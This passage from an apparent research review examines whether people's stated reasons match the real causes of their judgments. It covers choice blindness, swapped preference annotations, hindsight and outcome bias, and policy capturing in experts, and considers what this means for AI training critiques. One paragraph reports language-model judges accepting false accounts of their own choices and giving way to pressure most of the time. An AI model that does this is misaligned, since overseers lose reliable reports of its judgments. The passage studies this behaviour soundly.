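Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a judgment by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a judgment, much as an onlooker would, rather than by looking back at how they made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read an application for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers made four judgments about the applicant and said how each fact had influenced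 them. Onlookers who never saw the application guessed how such facts would influence their own judgments.

| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the facts' real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with onlookers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

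The readers were right about what had influenced their view of her intelligence, but so were the onlookers, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an onlooker's guess. The earlier proposal to compare a physician's reasons with a colleague's applies much the same standard.

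They expect people to report their reasons accurately when the real influence is plausible and easy to notice, and when there are few other plausible influences. They expect people to overlook the influence of the order in which they saw things, of their surroundings, and of things that did not happen. The missing apixaban dose is an omission of this kind, but a physician knows what a discharge letter should contain, so she is more likely to notice it than someone judging a stranger's friendliness is to notice what the stranger didn't do.

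### Objections to the early studies

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position may not have been the real cause. If shoppers compared the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the latest pair, their choices were caused by this way of comparing, and they were not wrong to deny that position itself mattered. This is a fair defence of the denials, but a shopper who explained her choice by a finer knit was still wrong, since the stockings were identical.

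The philosophy article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused their decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. Whether a stated reason is faithful depends only on whether it matches what caused the decision.

Each correlation in the job application study's table rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each fact, so a value of 0.14 can't rule out a fairly strong relationship. Each reader also saw only one version of the application, so the study can't show what influenced any particular reader. Even if the coffee made no difference on average, a woman who said it had put her off may have been right about herself.

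Researchers who tried to refine the comparison with onlookers ran into further problems. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) quotes a 1987 review by the psychologist Peter White, who judged the original claim untestable. One of his reasons was that people may guess correctly why they did something without introspecting, or introspect and misread what they find.

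### Choice blindness

The same group had already published a method that avoids this problem. They asked people to explain a choice they had not made, so the experimenters did not need to find the true reason behind a choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of every 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

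Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when the count includes what they said in interviews afterwards. Even with unlimited time and faces that looked quite different, they caught no more than 27% on the spot. Some explanations fit only the swapped-in photograph, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had picked a blonde. Others must have referred to the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the substitute looked solemn. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so.

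Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as those of real ones. For their 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues collected new explanations from 80 people and counted words, pauses, laughter and expressions of doubt in 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. When people talked for about a minute, explanations of real choices contained slightly more nouns (8.9% of words, against 7.8%) and more positive adjectives (4.7% against 3.7%). Those were the only significant differences in more than 50 comparisons, and two or three would be expected by chance.

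A company therefore can't expect to identify made-up reasons by how fluent, specific or confident they sound. Johansson and colleagues mention, as a "radical reading" of their results, that people may also invent their explanations of real choices. The experiments don't show this, but nothing in the two sets of explanations rules it out.

### Swapped answers in preference annotation

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with the kind of work that AI companies pay for. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic. After half of the comparisons, participants saw a new page with one answer, presented as their choice, and had to justify choosing it. Four of these ten times, the page showed the answer they had rejected. It did not include the other answer or the A and B labels.

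Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 annotators missed all four of their swaps. Language models then sorted the 200 justifications by the answer each one seemed to describe, and Wu checked the results.

| What the justification referred to | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The answer the annotator had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Neither in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |
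| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |

One annotator chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object after the sun and moon. The annotator praised that answer for "specific and accurate information", so the justification was incorrect as well as unfaithful.

The finding that 91% of swaps went undetected casts less doubt on written reasons than it seems to. Only about a fifth of the justifications were clearly based on the swapped answer, while more than a third fitted the answer the annotator had originally chosen, even though the page indicated otherwise. The annotators in this second group may have remembered what they liked and barely looked at the new page. The classification is also uncertain, since a second round of checks reclassified 13 justifications that the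 first round had traced to the swapped answer.

Annotators could also notice a swap without it being counted as detected, because it counted only if they complained about it in the justification. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had never complained described what had been done, and 40% of all participants showed some awareness. They may have taken the swap for a fault in the website.

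The vague justifications are the largest group, and they may have little to do with the swaps. Wu did not sort the justifications of real choices in the same way, so it is unclear how many of those were just as vague. The annotators agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Many of them probably had no strong reason for their choice.

Wu also tried a version of the swap on 15 language models acting as judges. Each model chose an answer and explained why, then received a calm message that treated the other answer as its choice. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The models could still see their earlier explanations, which made the mistake easy to catch. When the first reply contained only the choice, four models accepted the false account significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1,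 whose rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every error. Open pressure had a much stronger effect. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time. Newer models may behave differently.

In a third experiment, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the verdicts at random. Reversing 16% of the verdicts halved the average gap between a small model's scores for the better and worse answers. For a larger model, halving the gap took 33%. Accuracy on new pairs hardly changed when few verdicts were reversed. The small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

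The shrinking gap is less worrying because a Bradley-Terry model should produce smaller gaps when its data are noisy. Suppose people prefer B to A 90% of the time, a score gap of 2.2. If 16% of verdicts are reversed, B wins only 77% of the time in the data, and the correct gap falls to 1.2. The model still ranks B first. Reversing the verdicts on the closest 30% of pairs did far more harm than reversing 30% at random, and annotators are least sure of themselves on the closest pairs.

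More importantly, the swaps in the human experiment came after the annotators had chosen, so they affected only the justifications, not the verdicts. The third experiment therefore shows what wrong verdicts do to a reward model, but not that choice blindness causes wrong verdicts. Wu did not train a model on the justifications, which would have tested more directly what such errors do to written reasons.

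### People who report their weights accurately

The best evidence that people do know their reasons comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, kitchen and traffic noise. Afterwards, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered to them.

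The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. In the simplest case, a person gives each option a total

value = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

where a₁ to a₉ are the option's scores on the nine attributes, from 0 to 1, and w₁ to w₉ are the person's weights. Take someone with a weight of 0.75 on size, 0.20 on the kitchen and 0 on everything else. A large home with a poor kitchen (0.9 and 0.1) is worth 0.70 to her, and a smaller one with a perfect kitchen (0.4 and 1.0) is worth 0.50, so she should take the first. A program works backwards from 100 such choices to the weights that explain them best. It also allows for shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute, because only 40% of participants weighed everything up in the full way.

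Other people, acting as onlookers, each saw all of one participant's choices and tried to work out the weights. Unlike the choosers, they earned a bonus for accuracy. The analysis included 723 choosers and 421 onlookers. The table gives the average correlation between reported and fitted weights.

| Choices | Choosers | Choosers who used more than one attribute | Onlookers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | about 0.63 |
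| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | about 0.32 |

The middle column matters because about half of the people who chose homes relied on one attribute and could score a perfect 1.0 just by naming it. The correlations stay high when these people are excluded.

The choosers' reports contained information that an onlooker could not extract from 100 of their choices, which is evidence of self-knowledge by Nisbett and Wilson's own standard. Morris and colleagues add that this information need not come from introspection, since choosers may remember earlier choices or have accurate theories about themselves. That caveat matters much less to a developer than to a psychologist, because a developer can use an accurate report wherever it comes from.

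The result also surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and none guessed higher than 0.80.

People were less accurate at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance. Neither people's ratings of their own self-insight nor anything else the researchers measured reliably predicted it, so a company can't identify annotators who give faithful reasons by asking how sure they are of them.

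### Why the results differ

Morris and colleagues named all nine attributes for their participants, in the table and again in the questionnaire, so nobody had to notice a feature or find words for it. Wu's annotators had two passages of unfamiliar text and an empty box. If something like the false impression in letter A drives a choice, there is no scale on which to report it. The fitted weights also cover only the nine attributes. If participants had favoured whichever home was on the right of the screen, as the shoppers favoured the stockings on the right, the model would have had no weight for it, and leaving it out would not have made anyone's report look less accurate. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that people know how they used the listed attributes, but little evidence about whether they know what else influenced their choices.

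Repetition probably helped as well. The participants had been told at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and after 100 similar decisions many had something close to a rule, such as always taking the bigger home. A rule is easier to report than the reason for a single choice, but a critique is about a single letter. A physician may know that she generally cares most about medication changes and still be mistaken about why she rejected that letter.

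The reports also took different forms. Marking nine scales forces people to consider every attribute, while a short written explanation usually mentions only one or two. Morris and colleagues asked participants to describe their choices in their own words before showing them the scales, but did not analyse these descriptions in the article. Comparing them with the fitted weights would be an easy way to find out how much accurate information about their reasons people leave out when they write freely.

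Choice blindness experiments measure whether people notice that they are explaining a choice they did not make. Someone who fails to notice may still have known her reasons when she chose.

An expert who writes a critique knows the usual attributes of good work in her field and has judged many examples, as in the study of homes and films. But she writes free prose about one new piece of work, as Wu's annotators did. No experiment described here changes only one of these conditions. Researchers could do so by having physicians compare many letters that vary in known ways, with half the physicians reporting their reasons on scales and half in prose.

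### When giving reasons changes the judgment

Asking people for reasons can also change their judgment. Timothy Wilson, of the stocking study, and Jonathan Schooler tested this in *Thinking Too Much* (1991). Students tasted five strawberry jams that trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had already ranked. Among students who only tasted and rated the jams, the average correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler propose that people settle on reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their liking to fit.

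This complicates the belief of Wang, Liu and colleagues that annotators judge more carefully when they must justify a verdict, though both effects may be real. The jam tasters analysed their reasons before rating, so a company could reduce the risk by recording the verdict first. However, an annotator who knows they will have to give a reason may still choose whichever answer is easier to defend.

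Schooler has also studied how describing an experience affects memory. In *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (1996), Joseph Melcher and Schooler had people taste a wine, describe it or do something else, and then try to recognise it among others. Describing the wine impaired recognition in regular wine drinkers without training, but not in trained experts or people who rarely drank wine. Melcher and Schooler argue that description impairs memory when people are better at tasting wine than at describing it, and that training closes this gap.

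This kind of harm is called verbal overshadowing, and it was first reported for faces. In 2014 a large group of laboratories repeated the original study, in which people watch a video of a robbery and later try to pick the robber out of a line-up. Describing the robber just before the line-up reduced correct identifications by about 16 percentage points, while describing him straight after the video and then waiting 20 minutes reduced them by about 4 points. These results confirm the effect for faces and show that timing matters, but the laboratories did not repeat the jam or wine experiments.

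### From lay people to experts

Apart from the trained wine tasters, nearly everyone in these experiments was a student, a passer-by or an online recruit. Few had much at stake, and none of the choosers had years of practice at the judgment in question. The experiments establish that a normal, sincere person can give a fluent reason that had nothing to do with her choice, and this is probably true of physicians too. But the experiments' figures, such as the 9% detection rate and the 0.86 correlation, don't carry over to physicians.

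Expertise could raise or lower the rates. Long practice may make judgments so quick that little of the process is left to report. But Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report accurately wherever a profession teaches explicit rules for weighing evidence and corrects those who depart from them. They suggested this was why clinicians and stockbrokers had shown some knowledge of how they weighed evidence, in studies that a later section covers.

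They also pointed out that such a clinician may only be repeating the rules she learned, in which case a colleague could report her weights just as well. In the study of homes and films, both the choosers and the onlookers were members of the public. For physicians, the equivalent onlookers would be other physicians, who know the profession's rules and would be much harder to beat at estimating a colleague's weights.

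## Experiments on critiques written after the outcome is known

Physicians who review a colleague's decision often know what happened to the patient. AI companies create a similar situation when they tell an expert that an answer failed its test and ask what is wrong with it. Knowing the result can influence the expert's judgment, and the expert may not mention it when explaining that judgment.

Suppose the woman on apixaban has a stroke two months after she goes home. Halving her dose was right for her age and weight, and some patients have strokes on any dose. A reviewer who knows about the stroke may think the team should have seen it coming. This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an event was. The reviewer may also show *outcome bias*, thinking less of the decision because it turned out badly, even while accepting that a stroke was unlikely. The two often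 occur together, because halving the dose looks careless if a stroke seems likely in hindsight. Experimenters can separate them by telling participants the probabilities in advance.

### Hindsight bias

Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias. In the first, students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. For four groups of students, the account ended with a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each group was told a different outcome, so only one group was told the true one.

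| Outcome | Average estimate by students who read no outcome | Average estimate by students who read that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used accounts of a near-riot and of two people in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, telling readers that an outcome had occurred raised the probability they assigned to it, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

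Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won learns something about wars of that kind, so a higher estimate is not necessarily a mistake. In the second experiment, Fischhoff therefore asked students to answer as if they had not known the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher. Other students had to guess how people who did not know the outcome would answer, and their guesses were 8.7 points higher.

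The outcome also changed which facts students thought were important, and this effect matters more for critiques. The account included the statement that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students rated its importance at 5.78 if they had read that the British won, 4.11 if they had read that the Gurkhas won, and 4.28 if they had read no outcome. In the third experiment, students who knew an outcome also wrote more reasons for their answers than students who did not. Fischhoff suggests that knowing what happened makes it easier to see where to look for reasons. An expert may therefore list many reasons in a critique because they knew the result.

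Knowing the outcome has a modest average effect on how likely people judge it to have been. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which is about the same size. With a difference of 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who don't.

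Recent replications have produced different results. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. The effect evidently varies widely between groups, so we can't use these figures to predict how strongly it would affect a particular group of experts.

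### Outcome bias

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told people the probabilities of the possible outcomes. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. He has the operation, and in one version it succeeds, while in the other he dies. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind this and other medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

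Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. Each person saw only one version, whereas the students in 1988 had rated every version.

| Who decided to operate | Result | Average rating, 1988 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Success | 0.85 | 1.81 |
| Physician | Death | −0.05 | 0.45 |
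| Patient | Success | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Patient | Death | 0.75 | 0.90 |

After the 1988 experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should affect their ratings. Seven said it should not, but their ratings showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, and all four had rated the successes higher on average.

Most people in the replication thought they should take the outcome into account when judging a decision. The average answer on a five-point scale was above 4, and only 44 people answered below 3. Many people may therefore judge a decision by its result because they think the result is part of what makes a decision good, not because of an oversight. The 44 who thought the outcome should not count still rated successes higher than failures, at 1.71 compared with 0.96.

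Although most participants thought the outcome should count, only 116 of 705 written justifications (16.5%) cited it. When the physician had made the decision, 29 of 175 people raised ethical concerns after the patient died, compared with 16 of 177 after he survived. Any ethical problem with the physician's decision existed before the operation, so some people probably noticed it only because the patient died. The numbers are small, and Aiyer and colleagues did not set out to test this.

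In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students read about a classmate who twice chose which of two decks to draw a card from. A red card won $20 and a black card won nothing. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the proportions in the other were unknown. The students then said whether they would let the classmate choose for them in future.

Some students read that the classmate tried the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck is poor. Yet of the students who read that the classmate lost both times, 12 became less willing to let the classmate choose and 3 became more willing. Of those who read that the classmate won, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

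Only one of the students whose willingness showed the bias gave the result as a reason. Many others, especially those who had read about losses, criticised the classmate for choosing a deck about which nothing was known. That criticism is reasonable, but it applies equally to the classmates who won. Someone who read only the reasons would probably conclude that these students disliked unnecessary risks.

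### When a bad result is fair evidence

Judging by results is often sensible. Suppose that 80% of a hospital's decisions are sound, and that bad results follow 10% of the sound decisions and 30% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 decisions, 800 are sound and 80 of these turn out badly. Of the 200 unsound decisions, 60 turn out badly. A reviewer who knows only that a decision turned out badly should therefore estimate the chance that it was sound at

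80 / (80 + 60) ≈ 57%

This is well below 80%, but the decision was still more likely sound than not. A good result should raise the estimate only slightly, to 84%.

Now suppose that the reviewer has the complete file and knows everything the team knew. Whether the decision was sound depends only on that information, so

P(sound | file, bad result) = P(sound | file)

If the file shows that halving the dose was right, the patient's stroke should not change a reviewer's mind about the decision. When the reviewer can't see all the relevant information, the stroke is useful because it hints at something missing, such as a test that the team ignored. Baron and Hershey removed this reason for considering the outcome by telling participants that they had all the relevant information, although some may not have believed it.

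A reviewer can still learn something about future cases from a bad result. A stroke in a patient on the lower dose is weak evidence that this dose protects patients less well than physicians thought. That evidence is relevant to the next patient, but not to what this team should have known. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* cites a 2023 study in which participants showed hindsight bias and also made better estimates for new items. People may therefore misremember their earlier views because they have learned something.

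A program's test result can be much stronger evidence. If 80% of programs are correct, and the tests reject 2% of correct programs and 90% of faulty ones, a program that fails has an 8% chance of being correct. An expert who knows about the failure has good reason to look for a bug. A similar advantage may explain why the critics in CAFT, which could see the reference actions, wrote more useful critiques than critics that couldn't.

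### Experts who know the injury

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which patients had been injured under anaesthesia, and wrote a second version of each that changed only the severity of the injury. If the real injury was temporary, the new version made it permanent, and vice versa. They asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate or less than appropriate, or to say that they could not judge.

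Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The severity of the injury made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 cases.

Some of this shift may have been reasonable, because case summaries leave things out and an anaesthesiologist might suspect that a permanent injury reflects a longer delay than the summary mentions. But both versions described the care identically, and shifts of about 30 points are large for an inference about missing details. Whether or not the shifts were reasonable, they show that specialists' verdicts can depend heavily on something other than the care described.

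The cases came from a project that reviews closed malpractice claims to find the causes of injuries and ways to prevent them. APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* reports that the project's leaders examined reviewer bias because so much of the analysis depended on reviewers' judgments. A company that trains a model on critiques of failed cases depends on its experts' judgments in the same way.

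Radiologists face a similar problem when they review an old image after learning the diagnosis. If a patient turns out to have lung cancer, a radiologist who looks at last year's X-ray may see a faint shadow where the tumour is now. She may be right that the shadow was visible, but the colleague who first read the image had to notice it among ribs and blood vessels without knowing where to look. To find out whether he should have noticed it, a hospital could mix the old X-ray with ordinary ones and give them to radiologists who don't know the diagnosis. If only three in ten report the shadow, it wasn't obvious. A model trained on comments like hers might learn to report every faint shadow, even though most are harmless.

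### Critiques that fit the result

After the stroke, a reviewer might write that a patient with this heart rhythm needed the full dose of apixaban. If the woman had suffered a serious bleed instead, the same reviewer might have written that even half the dose was too much for someone so frail. Both critiques sound like expert advice and omit the result that prompted them.

If a company collects critiques written after strokes and after bleeds, a model trained on them gets contradictory advice about the same decision. With enough cases of both kinds, the contradictions may partly cancel out. But if most of the cases are strokes, the critiques will mostly recommend higher doses of the blood thinner. The proofs of Xu and colleagues assume there is no habitual error of this kind. A later section examines whether chess annotators have a similar habit of explaining a game by who won it.

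The dissertation *I knew it all along* found that writers with more hindsight bias wrote articles that distorted events more, and that reading a distorted article could increase the reader's own hindsight bias. It studied people, but a model that learns to imitate such articles would presumably reproduce the distortion too.

### What reduces the bias

Telling people to disregard the outcome does very little to reduce hindsight bias. In Fischhoff's second experiment, the instruction reduced the effect only from 10.8 to 9.2 points, a difference that chance could explain. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might help.

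One way to reduce hindsight bias is to have people think of other ways events could have turned out. But according to *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment*, the size of the bias depends on how easily the alternatives come to mind. A reviewer who quickly thinks of two other explanations for a stroke may see that it was not inevitable. If she struggles to think of ten, the difficulty may convince her that it was. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions reduced outcome bias.

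Hiding the result is more reliable, because experts can't be influenced by something they don't know. But the result can't always be hidden. A patient's file may reveal what happened, and experts may guess that a case has come to them because something went wrong. Mixing in cases that turned out well would make such guesses less accurate. Hiding the result can also make critiques worse when the result is strong evidence. For example, an expert who doesn't know that a program failed may overlook a real bug.

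Asking for the expert's judgment before revealing the outcome avoids much of this problem. The expert writes a verdict and a critique, then learns the result and adds a second note without changing the first. The first note has to be in writing because people misremember what they used to think. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

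People may also be less likely to change a judgment they have already given. Many of the students in the original bypass experiment said they remembered their rating of the earlier version and repeated it regardless of the outcome. When the physician had decided to operate, ratings after success and after death differed by 0.90 points among the students and by 1.36 points in the replication, where nobody had rated another version. The samples were very different, so this is only weak evidence that an earlier judgment limits the bias.

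A company that collects one note from before the outcome is known and another from after can use them for different purposes. The first is the better record of how the expert judges work without knowing the result, as a model must when it gives advice. The second may identify a bug the expert missed, and the company can check the explanation by fixing the bug and rerunning the test. Nobody can rerun a patient's treatment, so a criticism first made after a stroke needs a second opinion from a physician who doesn't know about the stroke.

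## Statistical models of experts' judgments

A reviewer may leave influences other than a patient's stroke out of a critique. To check for many influences at once, researchers can use the method from the study of homes and films, in which they fit a statistical model to an expert's verdicts on many cases and compare the model with her own account of how she judges. Psychologists call this policy capturing or judgment analysis, and have used it to study professionals since the 1960s. *Studies Reviewed in Part II*, by Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, lists 143 studies up to mid-1999 that used this or a closely related method, on subjects from hearing aids to burglary risk.

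The comparison tests whether stated reasons are faithful. It tests whether they are complete only for the cues that the researchers thought to include.

### A model with three cues

Suppose a physician rates eight discharge letters, which cover every combination of three features.

| Lists medication changes | Gives a follow-up date | Fits on one page | Rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 2 |
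| no | no | yes | 3 |
| no | yes | no | 3 |
| no | yes | yes | 4 |
| yes | no | no | 4 |
| yes | no | yes | 9 |
| yes | yes | no | 5 |
| yes | yes | yes | 10 |

The four letters that list medication changes have an average rating of 7, and the other four have an average of 3, so this cue is worth 4 points. The same calculation gives 1 point for the follow-up date and 3 points for fitting on one page. A linear regression of the ratings on the cues produces the same weights:

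predicted rating = 1 + 4m + 1f + 3p

where m, f and p are 1 if the letter has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. As shares of the total, the weights are 50% for medication changes, 12.5% for the follow-up date and 37.5% for length.

The physician then divides 100 points among the three features according to how much each mattered to her. If she gives 60 to medication changes, 30 to the follow-up date and 10 to length, her estimate is roughly right for medication changes, too high for the follow-up date and too low for length.

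The model is also wrong by one point on every letter, because it can only add up the average effect of each cue. The expert gives 5 extra points for fitting on one page if the letter lists medication changes, but only 1 if it doesn't. This is sensible, since a short letter is no help if the vital fact is missing, but a linear model can't represent it.

### Two stockbrokers

*Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) studied two young brokers in much this way. Broker A named 11 facts as the minimum he would need to recommend a stock, such as its dividend yield and the trend in profit margins. Slovic gave each fact two possible values and combined them into 128 invented companies. The brokers took the companies home, each spent about ten hours rating them, and then each divided 100 points among the facts.

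Broker A's points were very close to the sizes of the effects in his ratings, and Broker B's were less accurate. But both brokers' reports looked poor when Slovic measured importance by the share of variance that each fact explained, because that measure squares the effects and so exaggerates the difference between large and small ones. In the letters example, squaring would change the shares from 50%, 12.5% and 37.5% to 62%, 4% and 35%. Slovic preferred the unsquared measure, partly because one would expect experts to have some insight into their own weights, but that reasoning is circular if the aim is to find out whether they do.

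Five of Broker A's 11 facts had no significant effect by themselves, although he had given an elaborate reason for including each one. Four of the five did affect his ratings in combination with other facts. For example, he liked a high dividend yield when profit margins were falling and disliked it when they were rising. A simple linear model would miss these effects and make him appear wrong about all five facts. With 55 possible pairs of facts, chance alone would produce about three significant pairs, and Slovic found five pairs and one group of three. Two of the pairs also appeared in Broker B's ratings in almost the same form, so at least those are probably real.

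Slovic showed Broker A graphs of three combinations and asked him to explain them. The broker said that a high dividend compensates investors when earnings are poor, whereas a company with good prospects should put its money into growth. This is a good explanation, but he gave it after seeing the pattern, so it doesn't show that he had this reasoning in mind when he rated the companies.

He was less perceptive about his colleague. He had recruited Broker B as someone who chose stocks in a similar way, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.32.

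In *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman ask readers to treat their later experiment as an illustration of method. The same caution applies to a study of two brokers.

### Doctors and magistrates

The evidence on general practitioners (GPs) is less favourable to stated reasons. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) recorded which information 30 British GPs chose to look at while making prescribing decisions. The GPs' ratings of what had influenced them resembled what they had looked at, but not the weights in the models fitted to their decisions. The researchers suggest that doctors may know what they pay attention to rather than what influences their decisions. A physician who always checks the medication list could therefore cite it in her critique even when the list was correct in both letters and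 something else decided her choice.

An expert can also weigh the same information differently depending on the question. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* (Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues, 2018), 28 Irish GPs rated 34 versions of one invented patient with back pain. When they rated the severity of the case, half gave the most weight to the patient's present pain and none to his motivation. When they rated his risk of future disability, 39% gave the most weight to motivation and 14% to pain. The study did not set out to test self-knowledge, but it shows that a GP who says "I go mainly by pain" could be right about one judgment and wrong about the other.

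English magistrates decide whether to release a defendant on bail while a case is adjourned. *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001) compared a simple rule for predicting these decisions with two models that weigh and add up cues, or pieces of information about the case. Under the simple rule, a magistrate looks through a few cues and decides on the basis of one. This rule described and predicted the decisions better than the two models did. Some magistrates used cues that bail law mentions, while others used facts about the defendant or crime control that the law does not mention. They did not report these extra-legal cues as influential.

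The magistrates may have been unaware that they used the extra-legal cues, or they may have known they should not admit it. Either way, their stated reasons omit the cues' influence, so the distinction matters little for training data. The magistrates' confidence did not help identify good judgments, because all of them were highly confident and most were somewhat inconsistent.

In Dhami's article *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, the simple rule captured how benches in two courts were "passing the buck" by following what the police, the prosecution or an earlier bench had decided. Those decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. An expert who sees another reviewer's score before writing a critique could likewise follow that score, then write about the merits of the work.

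### Recognising one's own weights

People may know more about the weights they use in their judgments than they can express by dividing up 100 points. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, showed people sets of weights fitted to different people's judgments and asked them to find their own. The participants could do this, which suggests that studies that ask people to state their weights underestimate self-knowledge.

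Recognition is an easier test, however. If a physician gives most of the weight to length, and only one policy in the set does the same, she needs to know only that about herself to find her own policy. She could succeed without knowing how she uses the other cues. Knowing that she relies on length would still be valuable in a critique if she wouldn't have written it unprompted.

In another study in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 GPs tried a similar task and were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves than those the researchers had fitted to their decisions. So a doctor may fail to recognise her fitted policy because it is hard to recognise her own judgment in a row of numbers, even if she has insight into that judgment.

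### When several models fit

All these comparisons assume that the fitted weights accurately describe how the expert judges. That is reasonable for the eight letters, where every combination of features appears equally often. But if the longer letters in a real hospital are nearly always the ones that list medication changes, we can't tell from the physician's ratings which of the two features she relied on, so we can't check whether her stated reasons name the right one.

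In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* (Yang and Thompson, 2016), 34 experienced nurses and 63 students judged whether patients were at risk of sudden deterioration. The 25 cases came from real records, so the researchers knew what had happened to each patient. They calculated each cue's weight from its correlation with the judgments, ignoring the other cues. On this measure, temperature had a typical weight of 0.149 in the participants' judgments of written cases, but only 0.052 in the patients' actual outcomes. Yang and Thompson conclude that the participants relied too much on temperature.

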